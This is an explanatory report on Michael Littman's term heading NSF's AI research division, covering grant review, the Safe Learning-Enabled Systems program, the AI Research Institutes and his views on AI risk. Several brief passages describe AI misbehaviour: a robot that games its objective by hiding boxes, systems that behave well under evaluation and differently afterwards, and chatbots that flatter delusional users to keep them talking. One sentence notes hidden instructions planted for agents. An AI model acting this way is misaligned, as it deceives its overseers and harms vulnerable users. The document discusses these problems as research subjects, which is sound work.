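# Michael Littman's Term as Head of the National Science Foundation's AI Division, 2022–2025

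## What the head of NSF's AI division decides

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University who works mainly on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. From the summer of 2022 to the summer of 2025, he led the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS), the main division for AI research at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Before that, he chaired the panel that wrote the 2021 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which surveys the state of the field twice a decade.

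NSF is the federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. It does not regulate AI or the companies that build it. According to Mervis (2025), *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*, the agency receives more than 40,000 proposals a year and funds roughly a quarter of them. During Littman's term, NSF had eight directorates for the broad areas of research, and the divisions within them did most of the work of choosing grants. IIS was a division of the computing directorate, the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

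"AI division" is convenient shorthand, and slightly wrong in two ways. IIS funds a good deal besides AI. In NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, the directorate's chapter of the 2025 budget request, the agency sorted the division's subjects into trustworthy AI, data science and human-centered computing, which takes in assistive technology, virtual reality and the social effects of computing. ("Trustworthy AI" is a roomy label there: it covers deep learning, robotics, computer vision and even computational neuroscience.)

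A lot of NSF's AI money also went through other divisions. NSF planned to spend $344 million on AI across CISE in fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022, soon after Littman arrived. The whole IIS budget that year was $217.7 million, out of about $1.04 billion for the directorate. So even if IIS had spent its entire budget on AI, about $126 million of CISE's AI money would have gone through offices Littman did not run. In an interview, FedScoop's *Director of NSF's AI division discusses the tech's limits and opportunities*, he called IIS "kind of the home base" for AI but said lots of other divisions did AI research too.

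### From proposal to grant

A university team that wants to find out why language models confidently state falsehoods would start with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets a program's aims, rules and budget. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days from the announcement to write and submit a proposal.

The team also has to pick the right program, which isn't always obvious. In *STEM Update #25*, one of his monthly messages to the division's mailing list, Littman (2025) tried to explain where work on language models belonged. Work on their robustness, accuracy or interpretability belonged in a cluster of programs named Robust Intelligence. Studies of how people use them belonged in Human-Centered Computing, and models for a particular domain in Information Integration and Informatics. He admitted that the last overlaps with Robust Intelligence.

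A program officer, the staff scientist who runs the review, checks that the proposal follows the rules and then finds outside experts to read it. NSF required at least three in most cases, and under the rules it applied from January 2023 the usual number was three to ten. The experts write individual reviews, meet as a panel, or both. They judge every proposal on intellectual merit (the quality of the research) and broader impacts (what the project could do for society). A solicitation can add other criteria, so a program with a special aim, such as safety, can enforce that aim through the review.

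The program officer chooses among proposals with advice from the experts. Because the officer is assembling a portfolio, a proposal can win without top marks from every expert or lose despite having them. The officer may want several approaches to the same question, a risky idea that could change a field, or more people working in a promising new area. The officer also considers what NSF already funds, then recommends an award or a rejection to the division director.

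The director gives the final scientific approval for all but the biggest grants. A former NSF staffer told Mervis that agreeing to recommendations is a division director's "main job". NSF leaves more to its own staff's judgment than does the National Institutes of Health, the federal funder of medical research, where advisory councils have the final say and rely on ratings from outside panels. After the director agrees, a grants officer in a separate division checks the business and financial side, and only that officer can commit federal money.

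Littman described his role as "a final check" on both awards and rejections, and he split the work with his deputy, Wendy Nilsen. He credited the program officers and panelists with the actual vetting. The volume of proposals alone makes that plausible. Spread evenly over 37 divisions, 40,000 proposals a year come to more than a thousand per division, too many for a director to reread from scratch while also running the division.

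### Where a director has a choice

A director can effectively veto a proposal at the end of the process by withholding agreement, but cannot fund research that nobody has proposed. The director therefore has more influence earlier, when the division decides what research to ask for.

One example is Howard Wactlar, who became acting head of IIS in February 2017. *NSF/CISE Appoints Dr. Henry Kautz as Division Director* (Wright, 2018) reprints a letter in which the leaders of CISE credited him with a major revision of an NSF-wide program on learning technology. He refocused it on continuing education and retraining adults in response to technologies such as AI, so applicants then had to propose different projects.

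A director also influences how the division distributes its money among research areas. Littman told FedScoop that NSF had taken care not to "swing the spotlight at language models" and neglect everything else, and that older methods based on logic and explicit knowledge still had support. He said "we" throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of that balance was his own doing.

Brown University's *Michael Littman Appointed as Brown's Inaugural Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists management of the unit, funding decisions, and partnerships with other agencies and scientific organizations among Littman's duties at NSF. Managing the unit matters because program officers choose the reviewers and build the portfolios.

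Partnerships can influence the direction of a field as well as enlarge it. *A Message from CISE Leadership* (2022), an NSF newsletter from the summer Littman arrived, announced awards of up to $9.5 million, made with Amazon, for research on unfairness and bias in machine learning. Littman arrived too late to have had much part in those awards. The safe machine learning program that NSF later ran with outside philanthropies followed a similar pattern.

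### What Congress, the White House and the directorate decide

Congress sets the amount for each of NSF's broad accounts and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, typically also directs funding to some programs within them. For fiscal year 2025, Congress kept NSF's funding at the previous year's level.

The directorate's plans come next, and they could give a division little growth even when its subject was popular. For 2025 NSF asked Congress for 7.3 percent more AI spending across CISE, or about $25 million, but only 0.3 percent more for IIS, or $560,000. The big new item was $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, and the request raised a different CISE office's budget by exactly that amount. A division director could still move money toward AI within IIS, but the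 division would have received very little of the planned growth as new money.

The two review criteria are also out of a director's hands. The National Science Board, NSF's governing board, approves them.

The White House proposes the budget and can issue orders that bind the whole agency. Its 2026 budget request would have cut CISE from an estimated $952 million to $346 million. People above a division director could also override decisions on individual grants. Mervis reported that in the spring of 2025 NSF cancelled almost 1,400 existing awards, worth more than $1 billion, within three weeks. The agency was also planning a new body to re-examine proposals that had conflicted with a presidential directive on diversity, even after a division director had approved a corrected version. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*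 (2026) used federal records to trace the start of the terminations to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and found signs that the White House had flagged awards as well.

### Three years on loan from Brown

Brown's computer science department announced the two-year appointment in May 2022. Littman started that July. *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025), a profile in Brown's alumni magazine, describes him arriving at NSF's headquarters on a July morning, new to the job. He stayed for three years, then became Brown's associate provost for AI on July 1, 2025, and NSF named Nilsen acting director of IIS.

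Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025) gave his annual budget as $200 million in research funding. That fits NSF's figures for fiscal year 2023, when $202.6 million of the IIS budget was for research and the rest was for education and infrastructure. It also fits what Littman told the mailing list shortly before he left, that he and his deputy had approved more than $600 million since he arrived.

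Littman was a rotator, NSF's term for a researcher who serves at the agency for a few years while keeping a university post. This arrangement was common at his level. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, reported that in October 2024 rotators held 18 of the 36 division director posts and led six of the eight directorates.

Rotators are appealing because they know their field firsthand, including what it is like to depend on NSF for money. When Martonosi introduced him to the computing community in *A Message from CISE Leadership*, Littman said that his own government research funding had come "primarily from NSF CISE/IIS". However, federal personnel guidance from 2022, the year he joined, held that rotators could not supervise federal employees because they were not federal employees themselves. NSF continued to appoint them to supervisory posts.

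A short term also limits what a director can start. If applicants get 90 days to write, NSF decides within its six-month target, and the paperwork takes another month, a new program needs about ten months from announcement to first grants. Before that, somebody has to design the program and write the solicitation. In two years, a newcomer might see one of his own programs, or possibly two, through a full round. Meanwhile, he signs off on grants from programs that other people designed.

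One of Littman's predecessors was Henry Kautz, a University of Rochester computer scientist who became head of IIS in June 2018. According to *Henry Kautz*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, he led the National AI Research Institutes program while he held the post. Littman therefore partly inherited the institutes, which grew during his own term.

The post itself has since disappeared. In NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a memo to staff, the agency said it needed only 59 of its 143 senior executive positions and would move rotators out of that rank. It announced a new structure in December 2025, and NSF (2026) told computing researchers that thematic sections had replaced the old divisions of CISE. One of these is Computing and AI Foundations. (On its website NSF now writes "SI" in that name. President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace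 "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explained.)

NSF also changed its review rules on December 15, 2025, setting the minimum number of outside reviews at two and making panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. In its memo to staff, NSF (2025) blamed a much smaller workforce and a backlog from the 43-day government shutdown. Fewer outside opinions leave more to the program officer's judgment. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF will not, for the moment, make a further change to bring grantmaking into line with a proposal from the White House budget office.

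### Influence without regulation

Littman told Brown CS in 2022 that because AI researchers were now putting their ideas out into the world, they had "a responsibility to try to make sure that that's not a negative influence". He said NSF's way of acting on this was to fund "people who are researching those kinds of questions in productive ways". It could also mean changing how NSF handles proposals and awards, he added, but the department's announcement gave no example of such a change.

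NSF cannot make a company test a model or take one off the market, but it can use funding to draw professors to neglected questions. Littman told FedScoop that his division was encouraging researchers to ask whether anyone can understand what language models are doing and make them more reliable. NSF backs this kind of encouragement with money through solicitations, and the clearest example from his term is the safe machine learning program. His division's $200 million a year also had to cover robotics, computer vision, computer graphics and much else, so safety could only be a small part of it.

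Grants also train people, and that training may outlast any single result. Littman wanted NSF to train both the inventors of new AI methods and those who would apply existing ones to real problems. IIS set aside $13.1 million for education in fiscal year 2023. NSF's CAREER awards also support junior faculty. Percy Liang of Stanford received one in 2016 for a language system that prompts users to rephrase wording it can already interpret, using words it cannot yet interpret. People who start out on such grants can later work for companies or government, including agencies that do write rules.

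Those agencies also need evidence, which academic research can supply. In 2022, Martonosi highlighted a project from the Human-Centered Computing program, led by the University of Maryland, on the ethics of research that uses large collections of personal data. Regulators were arguing over how to turn old ethical principles into workable guidance, and nobody had good data on what the people involved expected. The project set out to collect that data from researchers, online platforms, users and regulators. Martonosi described its aims but did not point to any rule that came out of it. Such research is NSF's slowest route to influence and the hardest to trace, since the people who write the rules are free to ignore it.

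## Littman's research priorities and the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

The FedScoop interview, in which Littman called for more understandable and reliable language models, is his fullest public account of his research priorities at NSF. He gave it in 2023, probably between late February and early November. FedScoop mentioned NSF's safety partnership with outside philanthropies, which NSF announced on February 27, and reported that a working group was still planning the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. NSF's director announced that pilot on November 7, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

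Littman saw a trade-off between machine learning and rule-based programming. With machine learning, nobody has to work out every detail of a task in advance, but people have less control over what the finished system does. When a chatbot behaves strangely, he said, there is "no obvious way to intervene to fix it". In a rule-based program, an engineer can find the faulty rule and change it, but somebody has to write all the rules first. Littman expected the eventual solution to combine the two approaches, so he continued to support the older methods.

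### Doubts about language models

In the same interview, Littman said he was "very, very skeptical" that current systems could find good solutions to problems people hadn't already discussed. He thought language models could help solve the climate crisis, as some governments hoped, only if somebody had already written down the solution.

Later results in mathematics went against Littman's view. In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems, which had no written solutions for them to repeat. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Littman had partly qualified his view in 2023 by speaking of "the systems that we have now", and the 2026 models were far stronger. Still, the interview would have left readers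 thinking that language models could only rearrange what people already knew.

Littman gave a better explanation more recently, in an interview with Scallan (2026), *From teaching machines to teaching people*. He pointed out that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system can try a proof, find out whether it worked, and learn from the result. This is reinforcement learning, Littman's own field, and he called it "quite effective" in mathematics. A robot in somebody's house has no such quick, easy way to check its work, and it encounters too many special cases. He said the field is still "very far behind" on household robots.

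That account would also explain why climate policy is a harder problem than a mathematical conjecture, since nobody can check a climate plan quickly. But Littman offered it after the mathematical results had started to appear, and in 2023 he had made no exception for problems with checkable answers.

### Extreme risk

Near the end of Littman's term, the host of the podcast Digital Disruption asked him whether he worried about an AI takeover, in an episode titled *This Is Why Everything You Know About AI Is Wrong*, released on April 7, 2025. Littman declined to call the fear irrational and said that some very close colleagues worked on the problem.

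He also summarized the argument fairly. Humans may not be much more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees could go extinct if humans stopped caring about them. A machine somewhat smarter than humans might put humans in the same position. Littman accepted this as possible in principle but considered such outcomes "overblown". He was similarly relaxed about predictions that AI would soon leave people with no work.

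His skepticism came partly from a 2016 workshop at New York University, where he got the impression that people who called AI an imminent existential threat were knowingly exaggerating to get attention and were much less sure in private. He also argued that "fear is not a good motivator for creativity" and that researchers would make more progress in a playful frame of mind.

Neither point is much evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The first is a nine-year-old impression of other people's motives. The second is advice about how to do research, which someone who thought the danger was very high could also follow.

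Littman made a stronger argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He said the field has repeatedly underestimated how much goes into being an intelligent person, because people do so much without being able to reflect on it. He also noted that the systems of 2025 could not learn a new fact on the job and still know it six months later. Both are reasons to expect a longer wait for artificial general intelligence, but they get weaker as the systems improve.

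Littman practiced the playfulness he recommended. Baek writes that when a colleague at NSF complained that Littman's office was undecorated, Littman used an image generator to create a picture of a globe made of paper clips. The joke refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paper clips until it has turned the entire Earth into them.

Judging from the podcast, Littman was most excited about NSF's role in education and shared computing. He wanted the public to keep learning about AI as it changed, and he imagined a new profession of intermediaries between the people who build it and the people who use it. He compared the National AI Research Resource to the giant telescopes that astronomers share. He thought academics needed something similar because companies could just apply more computing power to a problem.

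By February 2025, Littman was unsure which of his priorities were still valid. He told Baek that new demands on the agency had turned the work into "nonstop whack-a-mole". He still hoped to finish a roadmap of NSF's AI work and some AI lessons for its staff.

### What NSF asked applicants to prove

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program closely matched Littman's 2023 priorities. It funded research on understanding learned systems and making them reliable, often with tools from logic. But he did not start it. NSF published the solicitation on February 27, 2023, about eight months after he arrived. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it followed "a year of negotiation", so the talks must have begun while Littman was still at Brown.

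IIS also shared the program with two other CISE divisions, those for computing foundations and for networks and computer systems. Only one of the four program officers came from IIS. Littman may have influenced the final text, but only his usual sign-off as division director is certain.

NSF's 2023 solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, covered systems with parts that learn from data, including general-purpose models that other developers build on. Developers had to ensure that such a system would not behave in undesirable ways once in use. Some of these behaviors are obvious, such as a crash or a wrong prediction, but a system can also fail silently. For example, a model might express unjustified confidence about data unlike its training data, or end up "competently achieving unintended objectives".

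That last phrase describes a central worry in AI safety. Suppose a warehouse trains a robot to keep the floor clear, and the robot learns to hide boxes behind the shelves. The robot does this well and without malfunctioning, but nobody wanted it done. Making the robot more capable would only make it better at hiding boxes.

NSF also wanted more than the usual tests, which score a model on a fixed set of examples and give little assurance about conditions outside that set. NSF conceded that proving a model safe for every possible input might be impossible, so it suggested that researchers systematically generate test data from conditions that were "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)". Researchers would also need ways to monitor a deployed system for hazards they had not foreseen. In some cases they might have to study a model's internal workings to find behavior that testing from the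 outside would miss.

A team that wanted to build a safer delivery drone, for example, would have had to identify the parts of the drone that learn, explain why they were appropriate, and state in plain language what "safe" meant for the drone as a whole. Its safety plan would have had to set out the conditions under which the drone should stay safe, perhaps up to a certain wind speed, and a technique for measuring how well it did so. The team would also have needed a plan to validate all this through simulations, prototypes and work with a real system. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of these sections.

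NSF ruled out work on protecting systems against deliberate attackers. It also ruled out research that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a team couldn't qualify just by building an image classifier that made fewer errors.

There were two sizes of grant. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over as many as three years. Synergy projects could receive up to $1.5 million over as many as four, but they had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF planned about nine awards a year for two years, at $10 million a year. (Five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants at full size come to exactly $10 million.)

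### The private funders

NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FedScoop called them "effective altruism-affiliated", referring to the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers, a quarter of the planned $20 million.

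To keep private donors from steering public research toward their own views about AI, NSF limited their role in selecting proposals. NSF staff ran the review and made the decisions. The funders could observe the review and read panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. NSF did agree to share the grantees' annual and final reports with the funders.

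Those rules did not address the choice of subject, where Open Philanthropy's money probably had the most influence. The LessWrong post includes thanks to Open Philanthropy for support that was "essential to creating this opportunity". If that is right, Open Philanthropy, which covered a quarter of the cost, helped persuade NSF to put about $15 million of its own money into safety.

Whether this was good depends mostly on whether safety deserved the money. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that it does, because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it lower priority, leaving a gap for government-funded academic research. The workshop brought together the program's grantees and other researchers in the area, who all stood to gain from more funding. Even so, the argument is sound, and economists make the same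 case for public spending on basic research.

NSF also had a practical reason to look for partners. Politico Tech's *Big dreams, small budget. NSF's director on funding AI research* (2024) reported that Congress had not provided the large budget increase promised in the CHIPS and Science Act, and that NSF's director was combining public and private money for AI projects. Other NSF programs had outside partners too. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), another 2023 NSF solicitation, listed Capital One, Intel and the Simons Foundation as partners. NSF also worked with philanthropies on a program for the responsible design of technology, which gave more than $18 million to 44 teams in its first round.

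### What the money bought

On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced the first round of awards, which gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than planned. The awards averaged about $991,000 each, or roughly $250,000 to $330,000 a year over three or four years, and were often shared between two or three universities.

Most of the projects dealt with machines that act in the physical world. NSF's list of winners included a Princeton project to monitor robots and step in before they do something unsafe, and a University of Virginia project to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to work on power systems.

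A University of Wisconsin–Madison project addressed the more general problem of how a model can recognize unfamiliar data. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label a horse a dog because those are its only two categories. The Wisconsin team proposed learning algorithms that would detect such data and protect systems in changing environments. Harvard's project was one of the few about generative AI. Its researchers wanted mathematical assurances, along with checks and fail-safes, that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended.

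NSF's summaries of these plans are too short to show how the work would be done. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes one Foundation project more fully. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania would first train a robot on a wide range of simulated difficulties, including the worst they could think of. They would then put it in a real environment, where it would have to recognize when something was completely outside its training. It would then have to balance staying safe against learning more about the unfamiliar situation, and the researchers would use what it learned in the next round of training.

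Matni thought some data would be much more useful than the rest. A four-legged robot learns far more about safety from slipping on a patch of oil than from walking on flat ground. The researchers wanted a theory to measure this difference precisely. They planned to test their methods in a search-and-rescue scenario with unpredictable terrain and weather. Matni said he was "okay with losing a few robots" as long as the robots eventually succeeded.

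NSF ran the second round in 2024. One $400,000 award went to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* explains that he planned to combine two kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, a system learns a model of how the world responds to its actions. In the other, it learns what to do directly from experience. His method would use the learned model to predict how well a safe course of action would work, then adjust the system's behavior accordingly.

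The program was small by NSF's standards. Its first round equaled about 5 percent of IIS's budget for fiscal year 2023, and IIS paid only part of that. If the philanthropies paid a quarter and the three divisions split the rest evenly, IIS contributed about $2.7 million, or a little over 1 percent of its budget.

The program looks much bigger relative to the field of AI safety. One commenter on the LessWrong post cited an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. That comparison overstates the program's relative size, because NSF's definition of safety included a lot of robotics and control engineering that such estimates usually leave out. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced a more comparable private program, with 27 projects receiving an average of about $370,000. NSF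 spent a similar sum in its first round but gave each project more than twice as much.

### Was the scope right?

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the rule against safety gains that came only from better performance. The post presented it as a ban on research with large "capabilities externalities", meaning safety work that also makes AI more powerful. A commenter objected that the rule was much narrower. It excluded projects that sought safety mainly through better scores on standard measures, but a team could still build a tool for understanding models that turned out to be more useful for improving them. The commenter was right about the wording, which did not require applicants to consider whether their results would speed up AI development. NSF was trying to stop them from relabeling ordinary machine learning as safety research.

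The exclusion of security is harder to defend. There was a case for it in 2023, since a $20 million program can't cover everything and a system that fails in bad weather needs fixing even if no one attacks it. But people soon began to use language models as agents that act on their behalf, and an attacker can hide harmful instructions in text that an agent reads. When the grantees met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, one of the four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses. Alur and colleagues treated resistance to adversaries as part of safety.

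They also reported that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods (the use of mathematics to verify software) or research on computer-controlled physical systems. The organizers invited specialists in language processing and machine learning theory to fill the gaps. This suggests that the program reached researchers who already knew how to write precise safety guarantees but far fewer who studied chatbots, probably partly because it demanded rigorous evidence. A rule such as "do not mislead the user" is much harder to express mathematically than a drone's required distance from the ceiling.

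The workshop, which Littman attended, also showed how far the field was from NSF's goal. Formal verification can prove that a small neural network behaves safely under stated assumptions, but it scales badly. Statistical methods can handle larger systems, though they may miss the rare events that matter most. Some participants worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

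### After the two rounds

NSF planned only two rounds of the program and archived it before the cancellations of 2025. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a grants listing, gives an archive date of February 15, 2024, 30 days after the final deadline and nearly a year before the change of administration. Some of the research may continue until July 2027. An NSF award record copied by GrantEngine gives that end date for work on small self-driving cars, co-funded by Open Philanthropy.

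In 2026, after Littman had left, NSF announced AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to fund university research on AI for national security. It covered several of the same subjects as the earlier program. NSF listed three areas: making AI systems understandable to people, keeping them under human control, and making them robust against deliberate attack. The third area is close to what the earlier program had excluded.

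Government agencies and leading AI companies helped choose the 15 research challenges, and the partners plan to revisit the list every six months. A nonprofit will administer a forum of universities, companies and government representatives that funds and manages the projects. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute, according to the agency's *AI Forge*. Its request described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to one year. Under the earlier program, a team with a $1.5 million Synergy grant could take up to four years.

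## The National AI Research Institutes

Each National AI Research Institute is a center that several universities run together, usually for five years, to study one broad subject such as farming, weather or online education. A single institute can receive $20 million, as much as NSF planned to spend on the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF leads the institutes program and shares the cost with other federal agencies, companies and a private foundation.

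The program predates Littman's term. NSF launched it in October 2019, according to Gibson's *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, and announced the first seven institutes in 2020. Congress then gave the program a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Among other conditions, the Act requires institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research, according to *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a report from NSTC, the White House council that coordinates federal science policy. The requirement therefore applies even to an institute for crop breeding, regardless of the current administration's priorities.

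### How NSF chooses and runs an institute

NSF's most recent competition began on August 1, 2023, with solicitation NSF 23-610. Teams first submitted a short preliminary proposal, with up to six pages to describe the project. NSF's response was advisory, so a team could submit a full proposal even if NSF had discouraged it. The last stage was a "reverse site visit", in which finalists present their plans to the reviewers instead of hosting them on campus. A university could lead at most two bids, and a senior researcher could join only one.

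For institutes due to start on June 1, 2025, NSF allowed 22 months from solicitation to start, more than twice as long as for an ordinary grant program and nearly the whole of Littman's original two-year appointment. Preliminary proposals were due in January 2024 and full proposals in May. NSF scheduled the visits for November 28 to December 20 and expected to announce its choices around April 2025.

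Winners were to get $16 million to $20 million over four or five years through a cooperative agreement, which keeps NSF more closely involved than a normal grant does. The lead university passes part of the money to its partners. NSF also required a managing director, separate from the lead scientist, and an outside advisory board.

Every institute has to produce new knowledge about AI as well as about its chosen subject. A weather institute, for example, has to use the problems that arise in studying storms to improve AI methods, not just run existing software on storm data. Institutes must also train students and build ties with outside organizations.

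NSF gave corporate donors a different role than it gave the philanthropies that helped fund the safe machine learning grants. Companies could not watch the expert review, but afterwards NSF could show them the proposals it was still considering, with unsigned reviews. NSF promised to consider the companies' views before making the final decision itself. A donor company also gets a free, non-exclusive license to inventions from the institutes it helps fund, unless it declines one. It may offer to place its own researchers at those institutes, but an institute can refuse.

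### Counting to 29

The usual total for the program is 29 institutes, which is hard to square with the announcements until the renewals are separated out.

| Round | New institutes | Renewals | Announced funding | Total funded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | about $140 million | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 | 0 | $220 million | 18 |
| May 2023 | 7 | 0 | $140 million | 25 |
| September 2024 | 2 | 0 | $40 million | 27 |
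| July 2025 | 2 | 3 | $100 million | 29 |

The 2020 amount is an estimate. When NSF announced the 2023 round, it put the total investment by NSF and its partners at close to half a billion dollars. Subtracting the 2021 and 2023 rounds leaves about $140 million, or $20 million for each of the first seven institutes.

The 2024 awards went to two astronomy institutes, one led by the University of Texas at Austin and the other by Northwestern University. NOIRLab (2024), NSF's center for ground-based astronomy, announced them on September 18. Each received $20 million over five years, and the University of Utah, a partner in the Texas institute, reported that the Simons Foundation was paying half.

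In July 2025 NSF announced five institute awards, three of which renewed institutes from 2020. The $100 million also covered a hub at the University of California, Davis, that connects the institutes but is not counted as one. The figure of 29 therefore counts every institute the program has ever funded, including one that NSF has declined to renew. The Department of Agriculture, not NSF, pays for five of the 29.

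Littman had no say in the subjects of the 2023 round. NSF had set them in its October 2021 solicitation, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes Accelerating*, and full proposals were due on May 13, 2022, about two months before he started. Much of the review probably happened after he arrived. The 2023 solicitation is the one NSF published during his term.

### TRAILS

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, or TRAILS, is the closest to AI governance of the seven institutes announced in May 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, with Cornell, George Washington University and Morgan State University as partners.

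NSF shares the cost with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, said that the ability to measure how trustworthy an AI system is and how it affects people "is limited". This makes it difficult for NIST to write useful standards for either.

TRAILS's distinctive method is participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help decide what it should do. If a county wanted software to rank applications for housing aid, for example, developers might ordinarily build the system and then check its error rates. With participatory design, applicants and caseworkers would join much earlier, when they could still object that the ranking relies on the wrong information or that applications should not be ranked at all. NSF wanted TRAILS to pay particular attention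 to communities that mainstream AI development had left out.

The institute set out to study what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical fixes deserve that trust, and which policies can keep AI trustworthy. Trust and trustworthiness are worth studying together because people can easily trust a system that doesn't deserve it. For example, an increase in users' confidence in a chatbot is good only if the chatbot is reliable.

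Participation also has limits. Applicants for housing aid know a lot about what unfair treatment looks like, but they can't tell from the outside whether a model will fail on rare cases. Finding that out takes the kind of technical testing that the safe machine learning grants funded.

According to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each institute in the round could receive up to $20 million over five years. On that schedule, the original award would fund TRAILS into 2028.

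### What "Strengthening AI" asked for

The 2023 solicitation had themes on astronomy, materials science and "Strengthening AI", the last of which is the most relevant to safety. NSF observed that AI systems were spreading everywhere, although they were not always reliable and often could not justify their behavior in terms people understood. For this theme, it wanted systems that performed as well as specialized AI but adapted to new situations as people do, and it required every proposal to pursue grounding, instructibility and alignment together.

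NSF used "grounding" to mean that a system should understand the concepts it works with. It expected such a system to recognize its own limitations, cope with surprises and resist malicious manipulation. (Five months earlier, NSF had excluded deliberate attacks from the safe machine learning program.) "Instructibility" meant that a system should change its behavior appropriately in response to explicit feedback, even from people with no expertise. Researchers would have to prove this by experiment.

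NSF wanted to judge the alignment of systems by how well they matched objective truths in their domain and "societal expectations and human intentions". Applicants had to include "rigorous plans to evaluate this capability".

NSF made a real commitment to alignment research but defined alignment loosely. Truth, social expectations and a user's intentions can conflict. For example, a user may want an assistant to confirm a false belief. NSF did not specify which standard should take priority. Its description of the theme also did not mention that a capable system might behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards, a problem that worries many safety researchers. A team could have met NSF's requirement with a careful set of tests that such a system would pass.

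NSF also considered it unsuitable for proposals to rely mainly on more data and larger data-driven models, unless applicants could give a compelling reason to expect a breakthrough. Its examples of suitable approaches included neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Companies were already spending far more on scaling up models than NSF could, so there was a good case for spending public money on other approaches.

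The theme's emphasis on neuro-symbolic AI matched Littman's expectations for the field, and his division was heavily involved. The NSF program page lists IIS staff as both program leads and all five contacts for this theme. But many AI researchers shared his view, and NSF did not say who wrote the theme, so the resemblance alone can't establish that he shaped it.

NSF planned at least two awards for Strengthening AI, but in July 2025 it announced only two new institutes in all, the materials institute led by Cornell and another at Brown.

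### ARIA and Littman's return to Brown

The AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA) has a $20 million grant to work on assistants that could safely support people's mental and behavioral health. Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist, leads it, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian is co-director. Its partners include Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the research institute Data and Society, and Google is among the additional collaborators. Capital One is contributing $1 million over five years. NSF had earmarked Capital One's institute money for the Strengthening AI theme, so ARIA almost certainly came from that theme.

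ARIA's plans fit the theme well. Pavlick told Brown University that an assistant for people in distress needs a strong understanding of the person and of how its own behavior affects the world, which is close to what NSF called grounding. She also wants the assistant to explain its recommendations. In the short term, the researchers hope to develop safeguards against chatbot responses that reinforce delusions or worsen someone's distress. They will also ask which systems "should even be built", and could conclude that some should not be.

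Brown justified the research partly by saying that language models have no mental model of the world and do not understand cause and effect. This claim is contested and a weak basis for a five-year project when models are improving so quickly, but the case for ARIA doesn't depend on it. A chatbot could reason well about cause and effect and still tell a delusional user what he wants to hear, because users like agreement or because its developer rewarded it for keeping them talking.

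NSF announced ARIA on July 29, 2025, four weeks after Littman became Brown's associate provost for AI. NSF would have chosen the winners while he still headed IIS if it had kept to its original timetable.

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars rotators, like permanent staff, from taking part in decisions that affect their employer's financial interests, and the university that a rotator is on loan from counts as an employer. Without a waiver, a rotator from Brown may not work on an award to Brown. NSF also bars former staff, for one year after they leave, from representing themselves or anyone else before the agency on a proposal or award.

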